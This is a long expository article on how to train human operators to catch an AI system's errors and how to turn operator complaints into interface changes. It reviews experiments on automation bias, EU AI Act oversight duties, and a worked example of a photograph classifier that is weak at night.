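On the review and bird tasks, people with both the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better overall than people with only the AI. The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People with only the AI tended to repeat its mistake, while those who also had the descriptions did not. On the satellite image task, people had little room to improve because they got about 90% right on their own.

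For fake reviews, the descriptions didn't make participants significantly more accurate where the AI was right only 20% of the time. This is odd because there were only two possible answers, so participants could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer, even if they knew nothing about hotels. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to override the AI. A description such as "choose the opposite answer for reviews with more than three exclamation marks" might have worked better than a percentage.

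A message at first use requires even less effort from the operator. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, used an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests with only 50% accuracy. They tried a gauge showing that figure, a table of example sentences with the assistant's decisions, and a slider that let people choose between fewer missed requests and fewer false alarms.

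In the first experiment, people who had seen the gauge expected an accuracy of about 68%, compared with 79% among those who hadn't. The gauge brought expectations closer to the true figure, but people who had just read that figure still overestimated it by 18 points. The examples made people feel they understood the assistant better, though nobody tested whether they did.

In the second experiment, people used the assistant on 20 emails. One version missed 2 of 7 meeting requests and highlighted 8 of 13 other emails. The other missed 8 of 13 requests and highlighted 2 of 7 other emails. Both were 50% accurate, but people rated the first at about 71% and the second at about 58%, probably because an unnecessary highlight is easier to ignore than a missed request is to find. The messages made people more willing to accept the second version but had no significant effect on acceptance of the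 first. They didn't improve task performance with either version.

People spent only 15 seconds on average looking at these messages, so they probably didn't learn much. Operators most need to know whether to look for false alarms or for things the system has missed, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. Greater acceptance also isn't necessarily good when the system is wrong half the time.

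Developers also need to describe the system carefully. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports that descriptions of an AI feature raised people's expectations even when the feature did nothing.

### How many failures to include

Rare failures seldom occur in a short session of ordinary cases, so trainers have to include them more often than operators would see them at work. But trainees also judge the system by how often it fails in training, and too many failures can lead them to distrust it.

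Suppose a trainer chooses 30 of the classifier's right outputs and 30 of its wrong ones, both at random. Most of its errors happen at night and most of its right answers by day, so the training set looks like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate in training | Real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 26 | 6 | 19% | 2.5% |
| Night | 4 | 24 | 86% | 40% |

Trainees will correctly learn that the classifier is less accurate at night. But in training it appears to be only 81% accurate by day, and they know they can get 85% right by themselves. If they take the training at face value, they will overrule the classifier by day as well and score 84% at work, when they could have scored 90% by accepting all its answers.

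The trainer can avoid this by selecting photographs according to condition rather than whether the classifier was right. A random 30 daytime photographs and a random 30 nighttime ones would contain about 13 errors, more than twice the usual share, but the error rate within each condition would still be realistic. Trainees would see plenty of failures and still learn that the classifier is very good by day.

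This doesn't work for failures that are rare in every condition operators can recognise. For these, trainers have to add failures deliberately and tell trainees the true rate, for example by saying that they will see ten failures today but should expect about one in 200 uses at work. A plain error rate is probably the best way to express this. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, almost all participants understood an error rate, but many struggled with a margin of error.

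Trainees may not fully believe the stated rate, as the email assistant's users didn't. Cabrera and colleagues faced a similar problem because they told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the cases participants saw. Making both figures true would have required showing each person about 130 cases instead of 30, which the researchers judged would take too long. They cite earlier research in which people agreed with an AI slightly less when they saw it perform worse, whatever they had been told about its accuracy.

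The trainer can check whether trainees overestimate how often the system fails by asking how many errors they expect in their next 200 ordinary cases. Anyone who answers 50 expects too many. It may also help to split the session into a part with many failures, clearly labelled as such, and then a longer part with cases in their normal proportions. The second part takes time and may contain no failures, but it lets trainees see for themselves that the system usually works.

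Real failures from the system's records make better training examples than invented ones. In the cruise-control experiment, drivers who had read about problems that never occurred started out with wrong beliefs about the car. Trainers who insert errors into a live system need to remove them afterwards so that nobody acts on them.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes duties on training and human oversight. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus changed one of these duties and delayed others. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

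Article 4 of the EU AI Act concerns AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. It applies to providers, who develop AI systems, and to deployers, the organisations that use them. From February 2025, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under an amendment that already applies, they have to take measures to support its development. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level.

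Articles 14 and 26 are more specific, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 14, as adopted in 2024, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it.

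Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because training someone to overrule a system achieves little if their manager won't let them do it.

Neither duty applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists their delay first among the changes that businesses should prioritise. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

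Articles 14 and 26 don't prescribe a training method or a test that overseers must pass. A deployer will have to decide whether a general course on AI is enough, or whether its staff also need to practise on the system's actual failures.

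## How well does training work?

Trials provide some evidence that practice on a system's actual failures works, and much less that general courses on AI do. Most of the trials are small, and they measure different things. Few report how often trained operators accept wrong outputs compared with similar untrained operators, which is what an employer mainly needs to know.

### Practising on a system's failures

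Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether people check an aid more carefully once they have seen it fail. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Some participants saw occasional wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Verifying a diagnosis required looking at certain information, and the researchers recorded how much of it participants viewed.

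Participants generally checked too little, but those who had seen failures in training checked significantly more. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to have checked the least. More checking should therefore help people reject wrong advice, but the experiment didn't establish that the training made them more likely to reject it.

With so few people, it would have been hard to establish that training made them less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Suppose each group had 12 members, and the number who followed a wrong diagnosis was six without training and two with it. Even if training had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in five. It is easier to study whether people check the aid's diagnoses, because researchers can measure checking on every fault, whereas a realistic aid is seldom wrong.

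The onboarding experiment by Mozannar and colleagues did measure final decisions, which improved on road images but not on the knowledge test.

### Learning the task with an AI's help

Operators can overrule a system well only if they can do the task themselves, so a trainer might teach the task without covering the system's faults. For *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Everyone attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In one version of the workshop, trainees saw an AI system's analysis of each case, which outlined the suspicious growth, estimated the probability that it was malignant, and gave measurements such as its volume. In the other version, the same instructor covered the same cases without the AI.

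In the first experiment, 336 trainees then judged 30 scans, half of them malignant. Each of the four groups had 84 people.

| Average accuracy | No AI during the test | AI during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The AI workshop helped people who then worked alone read about one more scan in 30 correctly, and people who still had the AI read nearly two more. Both differences were statistically significant. But the AI by itself got 25 of the 30 scans right (83.3%), so even the best group would have done slightly better by accepting all the AI's answers.

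The improvement of nearly two scans came from following the AI's correct advice more often. Trainees who had the AI during the test rejected its correct answers 22.8% of the time after the ordinary workshop and 15.5% after the AI workshop. They rejected its wrong answers about equally often, 66.7% and 65.5% of the time respectively. The AI workshop reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. That isn't surprising, because it taught people to recognise cancer, not the AI's mistakes.

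He, Li and colleagues argue, based on a second analysis, that the AI workshop also helped trainees reject wrong advice. This analysis counts the AI's answer as "malignant" only when it gave a probability of at least 95%. By that standard, trainees overruled wrong advice 81.2% of the time after the AI workshop and 70.5% after the ordinary one.

However, the higher cutoff changes what counts as wrong advice. The number of judgements in the analysis implies that the AI was now "wrong" on 13 scans instead of five. At least eight of these must be malignant scans that the AI gave a 50% to 95% probability of being malignant. A trainee who saw "80%" and correctly answered "malignant" would count as having overruled the AI. The first analysis is therefore a better guide to how people respond to real mistakes.

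A second experiment, with 240 other novices, found that people can also learn while using the AI. One group used the AI for the first 15 scans, then worked alone on the last 15 and got 87.7% of them right, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had the AI. Another group attended a workshop that showed only the outline and the probability, and scored 82.4%. The researchers think it mattered that trainees could always see the scan itself and had a reason to think about it, since the top 3% of performers won about $29. The experiment did not test whether years of such help would weaken manual skill.

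The AI workshop had one drawback for hospitals that rely on second opinions. People who learn from the same ten annotated cases may come to overlook the same things, and panels do best when their members make different mistakes. The researchers simulated panels of three trainees who decided by majority vote. Panels with no AI at any stage scored 5.1 points below what they would have scored if their members' errors had been independent. For panels working without AI after the AI workshop, the gap was 6.4 points, though they were still more accurate overall (73.3% against 70.5%).

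### Learning how a system works

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) expected operators to supervise a system better if they knew how it worked inside. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a job application letter with one. Whenever participants asked for suggestions, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had arranged for two in every five suggestions to contain a spelling or grammar mistake.

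Before writing their letters, half the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained how the assistant worked, for example that a language model generates a list of suggestions and the software then filters it. The second group did better on questions about how the assistant worked, but their letters contained more errors per word, a moderate difference of 0.67 standard deviations. They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word.

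Most people in both groups said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so the longer video can't have done harm by hiding them. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much, or that people focused on what the suggestions meant and overlooked the spelling. The mention of filtering may also have reassured them, because they could easily assume that the software removed bad suggestions.

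The evidence that the explanation did harm is fairly weak. A pilot with eight people had the opposite result, in which 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had the explanation contained errors, compared with 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main study, 42% of the group with the explanation were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this difference affected how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but it could still have affected the number of errors in the finished letters.

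The safer conclusion is that the explanation didn't help. The extra five minutes covered where suggestions come from, and knowing that does little to help people spot a wrong verb.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe work from 1994 in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers advice in a specialised field. The information brought people's confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so testing only their beliefs would have made the training look successful.

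### General courses on AI

General lessons about machine learning can reduce some people's over-reliance on a model. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2022), members of the public took short tutorials before making decisions with a model's help. Some cases resembled the model's training data, and others didn't. Among people who were already good at the task, some forms of tutorial reduced over-reliance on the model in the cases that didn't resemble its training data. The tutorials didn't change reliance among people who were bad at the task, perhaps because they had no better answer of their own.

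Physicians usually have the knowledge to question a chatbot's answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to write instructions for them and how to judge their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

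Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice on half their cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. If scores on the other half of the cases were unaffected, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared.

A 14-point loss is large for physicians who had spent 20 hours on a course that included critical evaluation. But the trial can't show that the course was useless, because it had no untrained group. Physicians without the course might also have lost 14 points, or 30. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether physicians did worse with faulty advice than they would have with none.

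Two related trials also recruited only physicians with AI training, so they can't show what the training adds either. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* recruited 60, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* recruited 72.

Long experience doesn't fully protect people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to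 19.8%. The ten correct suggestions at the start, like an onboarding session that shows no failures, may have made the radiologists less careful.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, people overestimated their scores by four points. Those with greater AI literacy were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. This correlation doesn't show that a course would make anyone overconfident, but it is another reason not to judge a course by trainees' confidence.

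### Cadets and the public

Some more encouraging results come from the United States Military Academy at West Point, which teaches all its cadets about AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

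The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. These people had done the same task in 2022 for a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024 as *Bending the automation bias curve*.

On the easier aircraft, cadets switched from their own answer to a wrong one from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to be out of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2% when they count only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjust for differences such as age and sex. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public changed theirs about equally often either way.

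The gap is large, but West Point's teaching may not have caused it. The academy selects its cadets, and they choose a military career, so they may have been more careful, or keener on identifying aircraft, before their first class. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample, and more of them studied science or engineering (59% against 36%). They also took the test three years after the public sample, when people had seen much more of AI.

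The practice rounds suggest that these differences matter. With feedback and no time limit, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, but they couldn't adjust for things they hadn't measured, such as how much people cared about the task.

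The same analysis gives reason to doubt that knowledge of AI was the cadets' main protection. They averaged 0.41 on an index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public. But after accounting for group membership, people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If AI literacy was the main protection, the analysis should have shown its effect, although it could have missed a modest benefit.

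Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public. That figure is probably misleading, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched answers. The cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of 516 trials, but only about half of those trials would have contained correct advice. That would mean they turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice, which is plausible only if they had usually given the same answer already and so had nothing to change.

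In the full survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. If people followed this pattern as they learned, a short course could take them from mild distrust to over-reliance. But the survey compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they learned. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about people who know the subject well.

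A proper test would be to teach a randomly chosen group of cadets about AI a term before the rest, and give everyone the aircraft task in between. All the cadets would have passed the same selection, so a difference between the groups would be much easier to attribute to the teaching.

### A specific lesson or a general course?

The photograph classifier shows why a general warning may not be enough. An operator who accepts all its labels gets 90 out of 100 right. Suppose a course teaches that AI makes mistakes, and the operator responds by overruling 20 labels chosen at random. About 16 of these will be day photographs, where the operator is less accurate than the classifier, and four will be night photographs, where the operator is more accurate. The expected score falls to 88.8. An operator who has learned that the classifier is weak at night overrules the 20 night labels instead and scores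 94.

General knowledge has some advantages over specific lessons. It applies to systems the operator hasn't used yet, and someone who has heard of automation bias may think to ask where a new system fails. A specific lesson can be taught only after somebody has found where a system fails. Some teachers combine the two. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI and then used an application with a built-in chatbot.

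To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would have to give some operators of a system practice on its failures, give others a general course of the same length, and then show both groups the same new errors. None of the trials above does this. For now, the case for specific lessons rests on the road-image result, the extra checking in the 2008 experiment and the fact that operators need to know which outputs to doubt. Employers shouldn't take a certificate in AI literacy as proof that someone can supervise a particular system.

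### Months later, at work

Very little is known about how long the benefits last. None of these trials followed people for months. The letter writers began their task soon after watching the video, and the trainees who lost the AI halfway through did better on the next 15 scans, which is only a short test of memory.

Drivers who read about the limits of adaptive cruise control tended to forget the ones they didn't encounter on the road within two months. This suggests that operators may forget rare failures fastest, because ordinary work gives them few reminders. Refresher sessions should probably concentrate on these failures.

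It is also unclear how well training carries over to real work, where errors are usually rarer than in experiments. Two of every five suggestions from the writing assistant contained a mistake, and the physicians who were given faulty advice received it in half their cases. People who see frequent errors have good reason to stay alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Training that works when one output in six is wrong may achieve less when only one in 200 is.

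The benefit of training can also depend on the mix of cases. Among trainees who took the cancer test without AI, the published figures imply that the AI workshop raised the share of harmless growths they recognised from about 57% to 67% and lowered the share of cancers they found from about 79% to 75%, though this drop could be due to chance. Half the scans in the test were malignant, so accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points overall.

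Suppose the same trainees see 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have cancer. If both changes are real, the new workshop would prevent about 100 false alarms but cause about two more missed cancers than the old one. Accuracy would rise by almost ten percentage points, but a hospital might reasonably decide the old workshop was safer.

Participants in experiments often aren't the people who would use the system. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, identify too little testing with target users as one of the main problems in research on AI explanations. They also found that studies had conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias at all. An effect measured in volunteers with no stake in the outcome may be larger or smaller among professionals who answer for their decisions.

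An employer can test whether training helps staff catch errors by randomly splitting them into two groups and training the second a few months after the first. In the meantime, a trainer adds a few deliberate errors to both groups' ordinary work, compares how many each group catches, and removes any that were missed before anyone acts on them.

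## How does an operator's complaint become a change to the interface?

Good training won't fix a misleading screen, and the people who use it every day are often the first to notice what is wrong. Suppose a reviewer who checks the photograph classifier's labels messages her manager, "It got another one wrong and I missed it." A designer can't do much with that. A useful report includes the photograph, the label, the software version, what was on the screen, what the reviewer did and what she had expected. A "report" button could record most of this automatically, so that she only has to write what she had expected.

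Next, a designer opens the same photograph in the same version of the software to see whether the problem recurs. One attempt is usually enough with a classifier, but a chatbot may answer differently each time, so the designer would have to repeat the request and count the errors. Here the classifier gives the same wrong label, and the designer notices that the brightened thumbnail makes night look like day.

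The team then decides whether to change the model, the interface or the reviewer's expectations. The model is part of the problem because it does poorly on night photographs, but retraining it could take months and wouldn't remove every error. Away from the screen, the reviewer correctly predicts that the classifier will get about 12 of 20 night photographs right, so the team starts with the interface.

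*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distinction for mistakes in hospital orders. In a planning error, a clinician intends the wrong thing, perhaps because they don't know the right dose. In an execution error, the clinician intends the right thing but carries it out wrongly, for example by clicking on the wrong drug. Wrong clicks suggest a problem with the screen, but a misleading screen can also cause planning errors.

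### Where reports come from

Complaints are only one source of evidence, and each source tends to catch different problems.

| Source | Good for finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | What operators believe, want and worry about | Habits they don't notice and details they forget |
| Observation at work | Interruptions, workarounds and what people really do | Rare events and operators' reasons |
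| Thinking aloud while using the system | Misread screens and wrong guesses as they happen | Mistakes made in a hurry, since talking slows people down |
| Near-miss reports | Mistakes that someone caught, and the circumstances | Mistakes that nobody noticed or wanted to admit |
| Logs of overrides and reversals | How often something happens, where and to whom | The reason, and wrong outputs that operators accepted |

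Interviews held long after the event can point designers to the wrong cause. Hospital clinicians sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient, and early focus groups and surveys suggested that the cause was clicking on a neighbouring name in a list. Researchers later searched hospital logs for orders that a clinician had cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. They phoned the clinicians soon afterwards. Spector and colleagues report that only 10.6% of the errors came from clicking on a neighbouring name, while 80.6% came from interruptions.

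A designer who believed the focus groups might have spaced out the names without fixing most of the problem. Someone returning from an interruption needs a reminder of whose record is open. A photograph of the patient could provide one, and *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* links such photographs to fewer wrong-patient orders.

When Spector and colleagues develop a new measure of this kind, interviewers call clinicians to check whether a quick reversal was really an error. They call within six hours and ask open questions about what happened, so that nobody has to begin by admitting a mistake. After an interview, they don't call that clinician again for three months. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* reports that 76% of the reversals counted by the wrong-patient measure were real errors.

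Logs provide far more cases than volunteers do. In one year, clinicians in a large hospital system cancelled 385,965 orders within 30 minutes of placing them. But a log of reversals contains only mistakes that somebody caught. If the reviewer had never found out about her wrong label, it would look like any other accepted output. To find such cases, the team has to randomly sample accepted labels and check them against an independent answer.

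Asking operators to give a reason for each override doesn't reliably show why they overrode the system. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of the medication alerts they overrode. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC". Comments can be more useful when a team reads them for a single alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes 98 comments on an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Some physicians wrote that the decision belonged to a colleague, which is a reason to show the alert to someone else. Others wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, which is a reason to check the patient's history before showing the alert.

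A case from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, shows why it helps to combine sources. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked at about 1,500 alerts that interrupt hospital staff. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Such alerts generally follow fixed rules rather than machine learning, but a team could investigate an AI system's alerts in the same way.

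Overrides of one alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. The alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. The log didn't show why overrides had risen, a panel of more than 30 experts didn't know the alert, and a technical group found no fault in its logic. People at the site explained the rise. The hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about the time overrides increased. The alert had originally been for infection-control administrators, but a later change made it interrupt nurses too. The nurses, many of whom were new, thought this kind of monitoring wasn't their job.

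Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert only to the administrators, without interrupting them. If the hospital had treated the overrides as a training problem, it might have taught hundreds of nurses to respond to an alert meant for someone else.

None of this works if people don't report problems. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists common reasons they don't, including a confusing reporting form, a lack of follow-up and fear that someone will use the report against them. The reviewer is more likely to report the next problem if somebody tells her what happened to this one.

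### What trainees' mistakes can show

Training sessions are a particularly good source of evidence because the trainer knows what everyone has learned. If one trainee in 20 accepts a wrong label on a night photograph, that person may need another lesson. But if 14 accept it even though they can all say how often the classifier fails at night, another lesson is unlikely to help, and the designers should examine the screen.

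A poor lesson or a very hard photograph could also make many trainees fail in the same way. To rule these out, the trainer can show them the original photographs outside the software. If nearly everyone then recognises the night photographs and handles them correctly, the software's display is probably causing the mistakes. If they still make the same mistakes, changing the thumbnail's brightness won't make much difference.

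Hospitals already use training this way. In an in situ simulation, staff rehearse an emergency on their own ward with their own equipment, then discuss what went wrong. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* reports that 74 such sessions revealed 106 different safety problems. For example, some staff didn't know where to find the defibrillator. The hospital could teach them where it is or move it somewhere more obvious. If team after team can't find it, moving it is probably the better choice.

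Training would help even less with a problem described in *Interprofessional Collaboration in Building In Situ Simulations to Identify Threats*, which is about a new intensive care unit for babies. After pressing the emergency button in a patient's room, staff couldn't tell whether the call had gone through. However well they know the procedure, they need a light or a sound to confirm it. The simulations took place in the ten weeks before the unit opened, and by opening day the hospital had solved 68 of the 89 problems they revealed.

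### Writing the user story

User stories come from agile software development, in which teams build software in short rounds and change their plans as users respond. A user story states who needs something, what they need and why. Draper-Amason (2026), in *AI-Infused Integrated Digital Maturity Pathway (IDMP) User-Story Framework for Defense Acquisition Transformation*, credits the usual form to a 2004 work by Cohn, and notes that user stories are widely used but that there is still fairly little research on them. The reviewer's complaint might become:

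> As a reviewer, I want a warning on images unlike those the system was tested on, so that I can check them myself.

The last part is the most important because it leaves the designer free to find a better solution. The middle part is the reviewer's guess at a solution, and here it has a flaw. If the developer tested the classifier mostly on daytime photographs, night photographs are unlike the test images, and the warning will appear. But once someone has tested it on several hundred night photographs, such images are no longer unfamiliar. Software that followed the story literally would then stop warning about them, even though the classifier would still get 40% of them wrong. The warning should therefore appear on unfamiliar images and also on kinds of image that the classifier did poorly on in tests.

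Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab describes a similar idea from a military project to design an interface for an AI system that runs surveillance flights on uncrewed aircraft. The designers introduced a "competency measure", which starts from the AI's confidence in its answer and also takes into account how the AI was trained for the task.

### Setting the acceptance test

An acceptance test is an observable condition that the change must meet before the team counts the story as finished. Programmers often automate these tests. *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development* (2018) describes developers capturing user stories as automated tests. An automated test can check that the warning appears on a night photograph, but the team needs a trial with reviewers to find out whether the warning helps them.

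A common way to write the condition is "Given, When, Then". For the warning, it could read:

> When reviewers label 500 new photographs with known answers (400 taken by day and 100 at night) with the warning switched on, on average they correct at least 25 of the classifier's 50 wrong labels and reject no more than 15 of its 450 right ones.

A comparison of two possible warnings shows that both limits are necessary. Suppose reviewers accept the label on every photograph that has no warning, and judge the photographs that have one as accurately as they would alone.

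| Version | Wrong labels corrected (of 50) | Right labels needlessly rejected (of 450) | Final correct answers (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| Warning on all night photographs | 32 | 12 | 470 |
| Warning on all night and half of day photographs | 36 | 41 | 445 |

(The figures are rounded, and assume that reviewers' mistakes are spread evenly over right and wrong labels.)

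The version with more warnings leaves reviewers with fewer correct answers than no warning at all, because by day they are less accurate than the classifier. It does correct more errors, and reviewers might well prefer it because it seems more careful. Designers who counted only the errors caught would therefore choose the worse design, and those who relied on a survey of what reviewers liked might too.

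The exact limits depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. If the photographs show power lines, missing a damaged one may be far worse than sending a repair crew to an undamaged one, and the team could reasonably allow more needless rejections. The team should set the limits before the trial, because it may be tempted to relax them if a design it favours narrowly fails.

### From the ranking to the release

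A team usually has more stories than it can build, so it ranks them by how much harm each problem could do and how often it occurs. In *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues (2025) scored problems from New Zealand hospital simulations from 1 to 5 for both severity and likelihood of recurring. A team using such scales can multiply the two numbers to get a score of up to 25. The brightened thumbnail might get 4 for severity and 5 for likelihood, for a score of 20. Multiplying gives a rare catastrophe (5 × 1) the same score as a trivial daily annoyance (1 × 5), so it is sensible to look at the most severe problems separately.

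Ranking a problem highly doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Weller and colleagues followed up 278 problems and found that hospitals had solved 28% of them within three months. They had solved 32% of those with an extreme risk score and 26% of those with a moderate one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The kind of problem mattered more, as hospitals had solved 48% of equipment problems but only 12% of teamwork problems. In interviews, the staff responsible said they fixed what was within their control but struggled with anything that needed another department. An interface story therefore needs an owner who has the authority to change the software.

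Designers also can't always remove an alert that operators dislike. At the Mayo Clinic, four of the eight alerts that most consistently contributed to overrides existed to meet regulatory requirements. Designers may still be able to change when such an alert appears or who sees it.

Once a story reaches the top of the list, designers build a prototype, which can be as simple as a drawing. Haque, Lapadula and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center*, worked with staff who answer distress calls in Boston. They observed the staff handling a simulated rescue and asked them to draw storyboards for several possible AI tools. Each group drew one storyboard in which the AI performed well and one in which it performed badly. Drawing the failure takes little effort and makes people think about what they would need to see when the AI is wrong.

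The researchers then built a mock-up that filled in forms from the transcript of a radio call. It underlined words transcribed with low confidence, such as "no, ours" when the caller had said "No Oars", the name of a boat. Among other changes, staff suggested hiding the transcript during the call because it could distract or bias them.

The staff also liked being able to trace a suggestion back to the transcript. One said, "It gives me confidence that I can verify the options." That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that staff would actually check the suggestions. Haque and colleagues say they would need working software to test whether the explanations are effective. An acceptance test for this tool could count how many wrong boat names staff correct during realistic calls.

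The night-image warning needs the same kind of trial, with reviewers who didn't help design it. If reviewers overlook the warning, the designers change how it looks and test it again. If reviewers notice it but reject too many correct labels, the designers might make it appear less often. When a version passes, the team can release it to a few reviewers first and watch the logs for new problems.

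The last step is to update the training. Reviewers need to learn what the warning means and practise with the new screen. They also need to know that a photograph without a warning can still have a wrong label, as about 10 of the 400 day photographs do. Otherwise they could start to assume that photographs without a warning are labelled correctly, and stop checking them.

### Using published guidelines

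Published guidelines can help a designer who knows what the complaint is but not what to do about it. Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction include "Help the user understand how often the AI system may make mistakes," which fits the reviewer's complaint well. Another is to let users give feedback during normal use, as the "report" button does.

Guidelines are too general to replace an acceptance test. Printing "90% accurate" beside every photograph would follow the advice about mistakes and still mislead reviewers at night. Some guidelines can also conflict with the aim of calibrating expectations. Microsoft recommends that systems learn from users' actions and adapt. Zhao and Xu (2025), who review guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, warn that adaptive systems can behave inconsistently. If the classifier adapted to each reviewer,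 its weak areas might shift, and what reviewers had learned about them could become wrong.

Dobbe recommends three principles from Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies the safety of complex systems. Designers should give operators more than one way to keep the system safe, let them act in small steps with time to see the effect, and make reversible errors visible before they do harm. Following the last principle, the software could also hold the reviewer's accepted labels until the end of the batch and show her all the night photographs together, at their original brightness, before it sends the labels on.

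### What user stories leave out

User stories begin with what users know they need, so they can't cover a danger no user has met. They also tend to leave out people who are affected by a system but don't use it. For example, a family living beneath a damaged power line can't report a problem with the reviewer's software. Some requirements apply to the whole system, including the cameras, the classifier, the reviewers and the repair crews, so no single user is likely to ask for them.

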